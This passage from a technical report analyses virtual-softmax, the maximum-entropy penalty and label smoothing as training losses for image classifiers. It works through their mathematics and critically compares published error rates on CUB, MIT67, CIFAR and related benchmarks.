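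It points exactly along the image's own features and is as long as the labelled class's vector. Its logit, written s from here on, is ‖W_y‖‖X‖. The labelled class's logit is s cos θ, where θ is the angle between X and W_y. The virtual class therefore beats the labelled class at every angle except zero, where they tie. The training loss is plain cross-entropy with one more term in the denominator:

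loss = −ln [exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) + exp(s))]

No image has the virtual class as its label, so it is always a wrong answer in the loss. Training can reduce the gap between its logit and the true class's logit by turning X towards W_y.

At test time, Chen and colleagues drop the virtual class and use the ordinary softmax. Keeping the virtual class would be impractical because the length of its weight vector depends on the label, which is unknown for a new image, and because the virtual class would outscore the correct class almost every time.

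### The added penalty and the limit of one half

Let p_virtual be the probability of the virtual class during training. The real classes share the remaining 1 − p_virtual in their usual proportions, so the labelled class gets p_y(1 − p_virtual), where p_y is its ordinary softmax probability. Taking minus the logarithm gives

virtual-softmax loss = −ln p_y − ln(1 − p_virtual)

The first term is plain cross-entropy and the second is the penalty. The labelled class's logit never exceeds s, so its training probability is never higher than the virtual class's. The other real classes always have some probability, which keeps the labelled class below 1/2 and the loss above ln 2, or 0.693. A training loss of 0.75 is therefore close to the best possible value, whereas under plain cross-entropy it would mean the labelled class typically gets less than half the probability.

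The limit of one half holds only if the last layer has no bias (a learned constant added to each class's logit), because a bias could raise the labelled logit above s. Chen and colleagues leave the bias out and state that this does not affect performance.

For the sparrow photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the penalty depends on the angle θ between the photograph's features and the sparrow vector. The table gives the loss at two angles. The virtual logit is 2.5 at cos θ = 0.8 (first row) and 2.02 at cos θ = 0.99 (all figures calculated here).

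| Logits | Plain cross-entropy | Virtual-softmax, cos θ = 0.8 | Virtual-softmax, cos θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 | 1.148 | 0.926 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.143 | 1.354 | 0.786 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.007 | 2.579 | 0.748 |

When features are loosely aligned, larger logits raise the loss from the first row of the table onward. When features are tightly aligned, the loss falls until the logits reach about 3.9 times their original size, then rises very slowly (calculated for this report).

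Two images with identical logits can thus receive different penalties, which is impossible under label smoothing or the entropy penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses penalties that depend only on the logit, with label smoothing as the main example. It shows that in a two-class linear classifier, such a penalty sets the same finite target logit for every training example, and training gathers the logits around it. Changing the penalty's strength mostly changes the length of the weight vector rather than its direction, so it has little effect on accuracy. Virtual-softmax does not fit this description because its target changes with the angle.

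### How large the logits should grow

To find that target, suppose all class vectors are equally long and every wrong class has the same cosine c with X, smaller than cos θ. The loss for one image is then

loss = ln[1 + exp(s(1 − cos θ)) + (K − 1) exp(−s(cos θ − c))]

The middle term comes from the virtual class and grows with s. The last term comes from the wrong classes and shrinks with s. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best scale:

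s* = ln[(K − 1)(cos θ − c)/(1 − cos θ)] / (1 − c)

Without the virtual class, the middle term disappears and the loss keeps falling as s grows. The next table shows the case of the 200 classes in CUB, with the wrong classes at right angles to the image, so c = 0. The formula and figures were calculated for this report and do not come from the 2018 paper.

| cos θ | Angle | Best scale s* | Labelled class's probability in training | Confidence once the virtual class is dropped |
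|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46° | 6.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 6.7 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 7.5 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 8.2 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 9.9 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Virtual-softmax penalises angular spread. It favours low confidence unless the network can bring an image's features close to the class vector, in which case the network can be almost certain. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 favours a confidence of about 0.90 on CUB, however tightly the features cluster.

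The ideal confidence hardly depends on the number of classes. At cos θ = 0.9 it is 0.85 with 10 classes, 0.83 with the 67 of MIT67 and 0.81 with 200, whereas under the entropy penalty with β = 1 it halves between 10 and 200 classes. Virtual-softmax in this form also has no strength setting to tune for each benchmark. Similar-looking classes do lower the ideal confidence. If all the wrong classes have a cosine of 0.5 with the image, it drops to 0.51 at cos θ = 0.9, even though the best scale rises to 13.4 (all figures calculated here).

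These figures describe training images, and test images usually lie further from their class vectors. Suppose training settles at a scale of 9.9 because the training features are tight, and a test image has features of the same length at cos θ = 0.7. Its confidence is then 0.84, whereas the loss at that angle is lowest at a confidence of 0.27 (calculated here). Confidence falls as the angle widens, but not nearly enough to minimise the loss. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), a study of how calibration develops during training, reports a related problem. Networks trained with the Muon optimiser had unusually large margins and near-zero ECE on their training images, but were severely overconfident on test images. The experiment tested the optimiser, not virtual classes, but it suggests that good separation in training is not a reliable sign of calibration.

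### Less pressure on the wrong classes

The virtual class also shrinks the loss gradient on the logits of wrong real classes. Each of these gradients equals the class's probability, which the virtual class multiplies by 1 − p_virtual.

The misclassified wren from the previous section has logits of 10 for sparrow, 5 for wren and 0 for gull. Adding a virtual logit of 12.5 reduces the downward push on the sparrow logit from 0.993 to 0.076, while the upward push on the wren logit stays close to 1. Virtual-softmax also adds a push of 0.924 towards a smaller scale (all figures calculated here). Training will still correct the mistake, mostly by turning the features towards the wren vector and shortening them, but the sparrow vector will barely move away. This could matter for look-alike classes, where moving the competing class's vector helps to tell the two apart.

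For well-fitted images, the virtual class gets at least about half of the probability, so the loss pushes down the wrong classes' logits at most about half as strongly as plain cross-entropy would at the same logits.

The effect of virtual-softmax at the start of training depends on the initial scale, s. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the real logits start near zero. With 200 classes, the virtual class then gets 1.3% of the probability if s = 1 and 99.1% if s = 10 (calculated here). Pereyra and colleagues wanted a confidence penalty that starts weak and grows stronger, and virtual-softmax does this only if the vectors start out short.

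### Two explanations from 2018

Chen and colleagues give two explanations of why their method should improve accuracy, the first of which they call "coupling decay". The loss is −z_y plus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and a first-order expansion of the logarithm contains a term proportional to s = ‖W_y‖‖X‖. Minimising the loss should therefore keep the product of the two norms small, much as weight decay keeps weights small.

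The coupling-decay interpretation leaves out the loss's first term, −z_y, which equals −s cos θ and cancels most of the effect when the angle is small. If the wrong classes are at right angles to X, the gradient term that shrinks s is p_virtual(1 − cos θ), while the wrong classes contribute a term that increases s (derived here). The shrinking term is a tenth of p_virtual at cos θ = 0.9 and a hundredth at 0.99. Coupling decay therefore describes loosely clustered features fairly well but tight clusters poorly, since the loss permits a large s when clusters are tight.

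The experimental support is mixed too. On handwritten digits, with features restricted to two dimensions so that they could be plotted, virtual-softmax cut the length of the features from about 100 to about 50, as the explanation predicts. Chen and colleagues also argue that wider networks need more regularisation and should gain more. They point to CIFAR-100, where the gain over plain cross-entropy rose when they widened the network from four to seven times its basic width. But they also tested narrower networks, and those gained the most:

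| Width of network | Error reduction on CIFAR-100 (points) | Error reduction on CIFAR-100 with augmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.88 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 1.68 | 1.51 |

On CIFAR-10 the widest network gained the least, so the results over the whole range of widths do not support the claim that wider networks benefit more.

The second explanation concerns how one training step changes the feature vector X. Chen and colleagues compare the step under the two losses for a well-fitted image, dropping the terms for the wrong classes. In their drawing, plain cross-entropy lengthens X along W_y, while virtual-softmax produces a shorter vector at a smaller angle to W_y.

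Dropping those terms is reasonable for virtual-softmax. The step is then proportional to p_virtual(W_y − W_virtual), and p_virtual is at least about one half. The two vectors have the same length, so their difference is mostly perpendicular to X. At cos θ = 0.9, the component that turns X towards W_y is 0.44 times the class vector's length, and the component that shortens X is 0.10 times that length. At cos θ = 0.99, these fall to 0.14 and 0.01 (calculated here).

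The approximation is worse for plain cross-entropy. The retained term has weight 1 − p_y, and the dropped terms have the same total weight, so the drawing may show the wrong direction. The paper's conclusion still holds because the whole step is small once p_y is close to 1. With 200 classes, cos θ = 0.99 and the best scale from the table above, virtual-softmax moves the features with a force of about 0.07, compared with at most about 0.02 for plain cross-entropy (calculated here). Virtual-softmax therefore continues to turn the features towards their class vector when plain cross-entropy has almost no effect.

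One NIPS reviewer of *Virtual Class Enhanced Discriminative Embedding Learning* (2018) also preferred the second explanation, calling its approximations more reasonable. The reviewer thought coupling decay lacked rigour because it ignores most of the terms. Although not fully convinced by any of the analysis, the reviewer recommended acceptance because the method was simple, probably a one-line change to existing code, and worked on many datasets.

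### The 2018 results

Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on several small-image benchmarks. The table gives top-1 errors, converted from accuracies, for their widest CIFAR networks and for ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. L-Softmax and A-Softmax, which Chen and colleagues reran in their own set-up, are two earlier methods that enforce a margin between classes by giving more weight to the labelled class's angle.

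| Benchmark | Plain cross-entropy | L-Softmax | A-Softmax | Virtual-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.70 | 26.18 | 26.09 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-100 with augmentation | 25.52 | 24.32 | 24.11 | 24.01 |
| ImageNet32 | 52.37 | 51.41 | 51.34 | 51.16 |

Virtual-softmax consistently improves on plain cross-entropy, but its lead over the two margin methods is tiny. On augmented CIFAR-100 it beats A-Softmax by 0.10 percentage points, or ten of the 10,000 test images, and the tables give one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. Its main advantage over the margin methods was convenience, since they need a hand-picked margin and a gradual training schedule. However, the NIPS reviewer objected that virtual-softmax came with specific learning-rate schedules too.

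On the CIFAR test images, virtual-softmax raised the cosine similarity between the features of images in the same class and lowered it between different classes, as intended. Chen and colleagues also reported lower error when fine-tuning on CUB. In a later comparison by Yun and colleagues, however, a DenseNet-121 trained with virtual-softmax did worse on some benchmarks than one trained with plain cross-entropy.

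Their last test was face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They trained a network to tell apart about 67,000 people, then compared photographs by the angle between their features. Virtual-softmax cut the verification error from 0.90% to 0.54% on a standard set of faces and from 5.41% to 4.15% on a harder set (converted from accuracies). A-Softmax with a hand-tuned margin and scale did better, at 0.43% and 3.55%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, which makes training harder to optimise and so allows human guidance to help.

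The scale formula suggests one reason. Early in training, the angles between images and their class vectors are wide. For an image 60° from its own class vector and at right angles to the others, the ideal confidence is 0.07 with 200 classes but only 0.004 with 67,000 (calculated here). A large scale would separate the labelled class from so many wrong ones, but with the virtual class, a large scale raises the loss until the angles have narrowed. Setting the scale by hand avoids this conflict.

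### Later uses of virtual classes

Recent papers use the term "virtual class" for several different devices, so not all of their results apply to virtual-softmax. Some methods use virtual classes to reserve space for classes that will be added after the first round of training. In its review of such methods, *Divide and Conquer* (2026) notes that the new classes may have features unlike those of the virtual classes, which can confuse the network. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (2025) gives its virtual classes their own examples and learned vectors. Each virtual class stays close to a real class, and the loss pushes the two apart to sharpen the class boundaries.

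*DECT-based Space-Squeeze Method for Multi-Class Classification of Metastatic Lymph Nodes* (2025) is closer to the 2018 method. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues sorted CT scans of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients into three grades of cancer spread, and added virtual classes to the softmax to make the real classes more compact. The average AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases and is 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.765 to 0.824. This estimate is rough because the test set had only 76 patients. In the first of three training runs, the 95% interval was 0.70 to 0.87 without virtual classes and 0.76 to 0.86 with them.

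Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *MaxSup*, report calibration figures in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*. They take a fixed share of the labelled class's target, as in label smoothing, but move it to a set of virtual classes and keep the wrong classes' targets at zero. They remove the virtual classes at test time, so confidence can still approach 1 however large the share was.

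On CIFAR-100, with a ResNeXt-29 network and a share of 0.9, this cut top-1 error from 23.46% to 20.16% (converted from accuracies) and ECE from 9.4% to 3.0%. Ordinary label smoothing was also most accurate at a weight of 0.9, with an error of 21.82%, but its ECE was 69.5% at that weight and 20.1% even at the usual weight of 0.1. A model can evidently be strongly penalised and still well calibrated if the classes that absorb the probability are absent at test time.

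Like virtual smoothing, virtual-softmax drops its extra class, but the two methods otherwise differ. In virtual smoothing, Zhou, Wei and colleagues typically use as many virtual classes as real ones, with learned vectors shared by all images, and choose in advance how much probability those classes should get. In virtual-softmax, the extra vector changes with each image, its target probability is zero, and the probability it actually gets depends on the angle the network achieves. The low ECE of virtual smoothing is therefore not evidence that virtual-softmax is well calibrated.

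## Experiments that fine-tune pre-trained networks

Researchers have tried all three methods while fine-tuning networks on the CUB bird dataset, and top-1 error fell in nearly every case. Only the entropy penalty came with a theory of why it should help with bird species in particular. In *Maximum Entropy Fine-Grained Classification*, Dubey, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argue that high confidence does most harm when classes look alike and training images are few. If most training photographs of one species share the same background, a network can lower its plain cross-entropy loss by memorising that background, and will then associate it with the bird. Dubey and colleagues accept a higher training loss in exchange for less memorisation, because the network only has to give the right class the highest probability to classify an image correctly.

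### Feature diversity and a bound on the weights

In their theory, Dubey and colleagues model the features of a pre-trained network as a mixture of Gaussian distributions with an overall mean of zero. They define the diversity of the features, ν, as the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This is the total variance, which equals the average squared length of a feature vector X. They call a problem fine-grained if its diversity is far below that of a large general problem such as ImageNet. When they plotted GoogLeNet's features along the two directions of greatest variance, the CUB images were more tightly bunched than the ImageNet images.

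Their first theorem connects diversity to the class vectors in the last layer. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the class vectors' squared lengths. Then

‖W‖ ≥ (ln K − average entropy) / (2√ν)

The proof starts from the earlier identity H = L − m, where L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials and m is the probability-weighted average logit. If the longest class vector has length R, every logit lies between −R‖X‖ and R‖X‖. So m is at most R‖X‖ and L is at least ln K − R‖X‖, which gives H ≥ ln K − 2R‖X‖. The average of ‖X‖ over images is at most √ν, and R is at most ‖W‖. Substituting these bounds and rearranging gives the theorem.

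The numerator is the average of KL(p‖u), which the entropy penalty reduces. On CUB, ln K is 5.30, so ‖W‖ must be at least 2.65/√ν for a network that is certain about every image, but only 1.15/√ν for one with an average entropy of 3. Cutting the diversity to a quarter doubles both minimums (calculated here). Confident predictions from tightly bunched features therefore require long class vectors. Dubey and colleagues connect long vectors with overfitting, because penalising the length of the weights tends to help linear classifiers generalise.

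### Why the bound cannot show better generalisation

The theorem gives a lower bound on the length of the weights, and training may produce much longer ones. Raising the entropy lowers this bound but doesn't necessarily shorten the weights. For example, if every class had the same weight vector, all the logits would be equal, entropy would be at its maximum and the bound would be zero, however long the vector was. Showing that shorter weights reduce test error would also require a separate argument. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that, because the theorem gives only a lower bound, the proof is "primarily expository".

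The bound is also loose. If the 200 class vectors for CUB are equally long, ‖W‖ is at least 14 times the bound (calculated here). The bound also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing all class vectors by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the diversity a hundredfold.

A bigger problem for the argument about look-alike classes is that diversity is computed without the labels, so it adds the variation within classes to the differences between them. Photographing a species in many poses therefore raises the diversity without making that species any easier to tell from similar ones. The varied rooms of MIT67 may count as diverse by this measure, in which case the theory would predict a smaller benefit there than on CUB. Dubey and colleagues did not test MIT67.

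The penalty acts only on training images, but a second theorem states that with enough of them, the average entropy on the training set is close to the average over all images. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the difference between a sample average and the true average, to a classifier fixed in advance. But training fits the classifier to those same images, and networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that raising entropy on the training images also raises it on test images.

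### The entropy penalty on CUB

The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. Dubey and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, replaced the last layer, fine-tuned with and without the penalty, and averaged the results over six trials. The table shows top-1 errors on CUB, converted from accuracies. The bilinear CNN, a network built for fine-grained recognition, combines pairs of local features.

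| Network | Plain cross-entropy | Entropy penalty | Reduction (points) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.81 | 25.63 | 6.18 | 10 |
| VGG-16 | 26.72 | 22.98 | 3.74 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.85 | 19.63 | 5.22 | 0.9 |
| Bilinear CNN | 15.90 | 14.73 | 1.17 | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 15.79 | 13.46 | 2.33 | 0.8 |

These reductions are too large to be noise. Even DenseNet-161's 2.33-point reduction amounts to about 135 test images (calculated here). The same five networks also improved on four other fine-grained collections, of cars, aircraft, dog breeds and a larger set of North American birds. Across all 25 combinations of network and collection, the reductions ranged from 1.05 to 6.25 points.

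Dubey and colleagues attribute the bilinear network's small gain to its design, which they think already makes the features more diverse. Having less error left to remove cannot fully explain the small gain, because DenseNet-161 started from almost the same error and gained twice as much.

The penalty weights are large. By the earlier calculation of the ideal training prediction, a β between 0.8 and 1 corresponds to a target confidence of only 0.24 to 0.29 on CUB, and β = 10 to about 0.045 (calculated here). The listed value of 10 for GoogLeNet on CUB could be a misprint, because the network's β is 1 on the other four datasets. Dubey and colleagues also use β = 1 in further tests of GoogLeNet on CUB, where the penalty cut its average confidence from 0.77 to 0.34. They call the listed weights "optimal" for each dataset, but CUB has no validation split. If they chose β by test error, the reported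 reductions in error are slightly overstated. This probably accounts for little of the improvement, since accuracy on CUB changed little over a wide range of β for the two networks they plotted.

Two further tests fit the idea that the penalty discourages memorisation. With the penalty, the network ended training with a higher cross-entropy on the training images but classified unseen images better. When Dubey and colleagues shuffled a growing fraction of the CUB training labels, the penalised GoogLeNet was more robust than the plain one. Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more certain of a wrong label, whereas the entropy penalty limits this reduction in the loss.

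The evidence about features is harder to interpret. Dubey and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of GoogLeNet's features after fine-tuning with and without the penalty, which they expected to make the features more general. They describe a narrower tail of small eigenvalues with the penalty in the text, but a longer one in the plot's caption.

### Dog breeds against random classes

CUB's classes look more alike than ImageNet's, and it has only about 30 training images per class. To separate the effects of these two differences, Dubey and colleagues built two datasets from ImageNet, each with 117 classes and 116,000 images. One contained only dogs and the other a random selection of classes. The theory predicts a larger gain on the dog dataset. The table gives top-1 errors, converted from accuracies.

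| Network | Classes | Plain cross-entropy | Entropy penalty | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Dogs | 37.72 | 35.09 | 2.63 |
| GoogLeNet | Random | 28.15 | 27.80 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | Dogs | 26.19 | 24.34 | 1.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 17.99 | 17.71 | 0.28 |

The comparison between dogs and random classes is better evidence for the role of similarity than the theorem is, because both datasets have the same number of classes and images. The dogs are also harder to classify, which leaves more room for improvement, but the penalty still removed a larger share of the errors on dogs (about 7%) than on random classes (between 1% and 2%; both calculated here).

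However, the comparison probably used networks trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned ones. In *Pairwise Confusion for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, Dubey, Gupta, Guo and colleagues (2017) ran the same check on a related method, which makes a network's predictions for two images of different classes more alike. They trained their networks from scratch, and three of the four plain error rates above match theirs exactly. Starting from ImageNet weights would also make little sense, because the network would already have seen the images. The check therefore supports the claim about similar classes, but does not show whether similarity matters as much when a network starts from good features.

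The earlier paper used three random selections of classes instead of one. Its method also helped more on dogs (1.3 to 2.1 points across three networks) than on random classes (0.2 to 0.8 points). Two penalties with different formulas gave the same pattern, though both results come from largely the same research team.

The CIFAR results are consistent with this. The entropy penalty cut GoogLeNet's error by 3.26 points on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but made almost no difference on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, so this comparison cannot show whether the penalty helped more because the classes are more similar or because each has fewer images.

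### Label smoothing beside the plain baselines

Dubey and colleagues compared label smoothing with the entropy penalty for three networks on all five collections, and the entropy penalty had the lower error every time. Their table omits plain cross-entropy, so it is hard to tell whether label smoothing helped. The changes in top-1 error due to label smoothing, in percentage points, were calculated here by subtracting the plain cross-entropy results they report elsewhere. Negative values are improvements.

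| Network | CUB | Cars | Aircraft | North American birds | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | +3.25 | −0.85 | −0.89 | −0.94 | −1.14 |
| ResNet-50 | −3.05 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.65 | −0.13 | −0.75 | −0.76 | −1.80 |

Label smoothing had lower error than plain cross-entropy in 14 of the 15 network-dataset pairs. The median reduction was 0.75 percentage points, against 3.52 for the entropy penalty. The exception was VGG-16 on CUB, where error rose from 26.72% to 29.97%. Also on CUB, label smoothing cut ResNet-50's error from 24.85% to 21.80% and DenseNet-161's from 15.79% to 15.14%.

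The drop in VGG-16's accuracy with label smoothing may be a copying error. The reported accuracy, 70.03%, also appears in the table for ResNet-50 on dog breeds. The 2017 paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. It lists the same 70.03% for VGG-16 with label smoothing on CUB, but next to it lists 72.65% as VGG-16's accuracy with pairwise confusion. Elsewhere, that paper reports 72.65% for GoogLeNet and 76.48% for VGG-16. If the label-smoothing figure also belongs to GoogLeNet, then smoothing cut that network's error from 31.81% to 29.97%, and the table's only drop in accuracy disappears.

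The large gain for ResNet-50 is doubtful too. The 2017 paper reports the network's plain accuracy on CUB as 78.15%, while the 2018 paper reports 75.15%. A one-digit typo would explain the difference, and the two papers report identical plain results for this network on three of the other four datasets. With the higher baseline, the gain from label smoothing shrinks from 3.05 points to 0.05, and the gain from the entropy penalty shrinks from 5.22 to 2.22. Label smoothing's two largest changes, one a gain and the other a loss, could therefore both be errors.

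Tuning may also have favoured the entropy penalty. Dubey and colleagues list a separate β for each network and dataset but report no ε. The best ε can also vary between datasets. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which fine-tunes networks that must also detect birds of unfamiliar species, follows earlier work in using a base ε of 0.3 on CUB and 0.2 on cars and aircraft. If the 2018 experiments used the customary 0.1 throughout, they tuned the entropy penalty but not label smoothing.

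### Virtual-softmax and its rivals

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GoogLeNet, also from ImageNet weights. They replaced the last layer and trained it at ten times the learning rate of the pre-trained layers. They reran the margin methods L-Softmax and A-Softmax under the same conditions, along with Noisy Softmax, which adds random noise to the softmax during training. The table shows top-1 errors on CUB, converted from accuracies.

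| Loss | GoogLeNet V1 | GoogLeNet V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 26.5 | 22.8 |
| Noisy Softmax | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| A-Softmax | 24.8 | 19.8 |
| L-Softmax | 23.5 | 19.5 |
| Virtual-softmax | 22.9 | 18.9 |

Virtual-softmax cut the error by 3.6 and 3.9 points, more than on any of the small-image benchmarks in the same paper. It did so despite its weaker pressure on competing class vectors, which might have hurt accuracy on species that look alike.

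However, most of the gain does not require a virtual class. L-Softmax, which has none, came within 0.6 points of virtual-softmax on both networks, or about 35 test images (calculated here), again with no spread reported over repeated runs. The results are good evidence that pulling an image's features towards its class vector helps on CUB, but weaker evidence that virtual-softmax is the best way to do it.

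### Baselines that differ more than the methods

The error rates for the first version of GoogLeNet do not show that virtual-softmax works better than the entropy penalty, because the two experiments had different baselines. Chen and colleagues reduced the error from 26.5% to 22.9% with virtual-softmax, while Dubey and colleagues reduced it from 31.81% to 25.63% with the entropy penalty. The baselines differ by 5.3 points, more than the 3.6 points gained from virtual-softmax. Dubey and colleagues' network with the penalty beat Chen and colleagues' plain network by less than a point.

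Fine-tuning involves many choices besides the loss, such as learning rates, image size and length of training. A weak training setup leaves more errors for a penalty to remove, so comparing error reductions across papers is no more reliable than comparing final errors. The 5.22-point reduction for ResNet-50, for example, depends heavily on one doubtful baseline.

In both papers, the researchers had proposed or championed the method that won, so they had more reason to tune it carefully than to improve the plain baseline or the rival methods. Dubey and colleagues leave out virtual-softmax, and Chen and colleagues leave out label smoothing and the entropy penalty. The experiments support the claim that each method can help a fine-tuned network on CUB, but they are not enough to rank the three.

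### Newer networks and stronger starting weights

More recent papers test label smoothing as a baseline for other methods. Zhou and colleagues compared it with MaxSup, their variant that penalises the highest logit instead of the labelled one. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) compared it with a method that adjusts ε for each image. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate), both starting from ImageNet weights. The table combines their results with those from 2018 (top-1 errors on CUB, converted from accuracies).

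| Year | Network | Plain cross-entropy | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | VGG-16 | 26.72 | 29.97 |
| 2018 | ResNet-50 | 24.85 | 21.80 |
| 2018 | DenseNet-161 | 15.79 | 15.14 |
| 2025 | Not named | 19.12 | 18.04 |
| 2026 | ResNet-101 | 29.17 | 28.28 |
| 2026 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 34.38 | 17.26 |

The 2025 paper does not name the network behind its CUB result, but an error below 20% suggests it was pre-trained. Bahavan and colleagues used an ε of 0.05 on CUB. They chose the settings on a different image collection, not the CUB test images, but ran each method only once.

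The plain cross-entropy run behind the vision transformer's 17-point gain probably went wrong. Its error was higher than the older ResNet-101's, and all eight alternative losses in the comparison lowered it by at least nine points. On aircraft, the same transformer gained only 1.2 points from label smoothing. Other researchers have fine-tuned transformers to much lower errors on CUB. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports about 15.5%, averaged over three runs, for one that also started from ImageNet weights. Plain cross-entropy may be a poor loss for this kind of network on small datasets, but one run is not enough to tell that apart from bad luck or poor tuning.

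Without the transformer and the two doubtful results from 2018, the reductions in error are 0.65, 1.08 and 0.89 points. They come from three teams, whose networks had errors between 16% and 29% without label smoothing. A reduction of about one point is therefore a reasonable expectation when fine-tuning on CUB with label smoothing. Each gain is small enough for noise to matter, but their agreement makes chance a less likely explanation.

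The entropy penalty has no comparable check. Bahavan and colleagues test it when training from scratch on small images, but not when fine-tuning on CUB. Neither recent comparison includes virtual-softmax. The evidence for the larger fine-tuning gains of these two methods therefore still comes only from the 2018 papers.

Better pre-training can matter more than a change of method. *Rethinking the Fully Hyperbolic Vision Transformer in Polar Coordinates* (2026) compares transformers that represent images in different geometries. The new design beat an ordinary transformer, but another ordinary transformer with stronger pre-training had an error of 20.1% on CUB, 3.1 points lower than the new design's. A penalty that reduces error by one point is easy to miss among differences of that size. The recent label-smoothing results do not cover networks pre-trained on far more data than ImageNet, and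 those networks might have less room to improve.

Label smoothing during pre-training can also affect a comparison. Zhou and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet with different losses, froze their features and fitted a linear classifier to CUB. The error was 29.79% with features from plain cross-entropy and 35.50% with features from label smoothing (converted from accuracies), even though label smoothing had improved accuracy on ImageNet. The error on CUB was probably higher because label smoothing produces tighter clusters, which discard differences within a class. ImageNet has a limited number of bird classes, so some of the discarded differences may be those that separate species in CUB.

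A plain baseline on CUB may therefore already show the effects of label smoothing if its starting weights were trained with it. Full fine-tuning can probably undo much of the damage, since it changes the features as well as the last layer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to label every pixel of an image. The one pre-trained with label smoothing scored 42.4 on the standard overlap measure, and the one pre-trained with plain cross-entropy scored 42.1.

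## The comparison on networks trained from scratch

Yun and colleagues compared all three methods on networks that started from random weights. None of the fine-tuning papers compared all three. All three methods lowered top-1 error on CUB. On MIT67 they lowered it slightly with one network and raised it with the other.

The comparison was run to test a fourth method, class-wise self-knowledge distillation (CS-KD). For each training image, CS-KD draws a second image of the same class and uses the network's current prediction for that second image as a fixed soft target. It then adds a weighted KL divergence term to plain cross-entropy to pull the first image's prediction towards that target. As a result, two photographs of the same species end up with similar probabilities for the wrong species as well as the right one.

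Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the much deeper DenseNet-121. Besides CUB and MIT67, they tested on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 ImageNet classes) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Each run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after epochs 100 and 150, and the weight decay was 0.0001. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

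### Top-1 error on birds and indoor scenes

The table gives top-1 error in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Loss | CUB, ResNet-18 | CUB, DenseNet-121 | MIT67, ResNet-18 | MIT67, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 46.00 ± 1.43 | 42.30 ± 0.44 | 44.75 ± 0.80 | 41.79 ± 0.19 |
| Label smoothing | 42.99 ± 0.99 | 40.63 ± 0.24 | 44.40 ± 0.71 | 42.24 ± 1.23 |
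| Maximum-entropy penalty | 39.86 ± 1.11 | 37.51 ± 0.71 | 43.36 ± 1.62 | 43.48 ± 1.30 |
| Virtual-softmax | 35.03 ± 0.51 | 33.85 ± 0.75 | 42.86 ± 0.71 | 43.66 ± 0.30 |
| CS-KD | 33.28 ± 0.99 | 30.83 ± 0.39 | 40.45 ± 0.45 | 40.02 ± 0.91 |

On CUB, virtual-softmax has the lowest error for both networks, followed by the entropy penalty, label smoothing and plain cross-entropy. Virtual-softmax lowers ResNet-18's error by 10.97 percentage points, or about 636 of the 5,794 test images (calculated here). This reduction is roughly three times the one for the fine-tuned GoogLeNets, which started with lower error.

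On MIT67 the order depends on the network. With ResNet-18 it matches the order on CUB, though the gaps are small. With DenseNet-121 it is reversed, with plain cross-entropy first and virtual-softmax last. Virtual-softmax gains 1.89 points with ResNet-18 and loses 1.87 with DenseNet-121.

The reversal is partly due to the change of network affecting each loss differently. Moving from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 cut the error on MIT67 by 2.96 points under plain cross-entropy and by 2.16 under label smoothing. The error hardly changed under the entropy penalty and rose by 0.80 points under virtual-softmax (calculated here).

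### The other three datasets

The next table shows the change in top-1 error relative to plain cross-entropy, in percentage points (calculated here from the reported means). Negative values are improvements.

| Dataset | Network | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Virtual-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | −2.02 | −1.99 | −1.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | −0.35 | +0.64 | +1.43 |
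| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | −0.44 | −1.76 | −1.12 |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet-121 | −0.47 | −0.83 | +2.36 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-18 | −0.99 | −3.88 | −4.81 |
| Stanford Dogs | DenseNet-121 | −2.00 | −3.87 | −2.84 |

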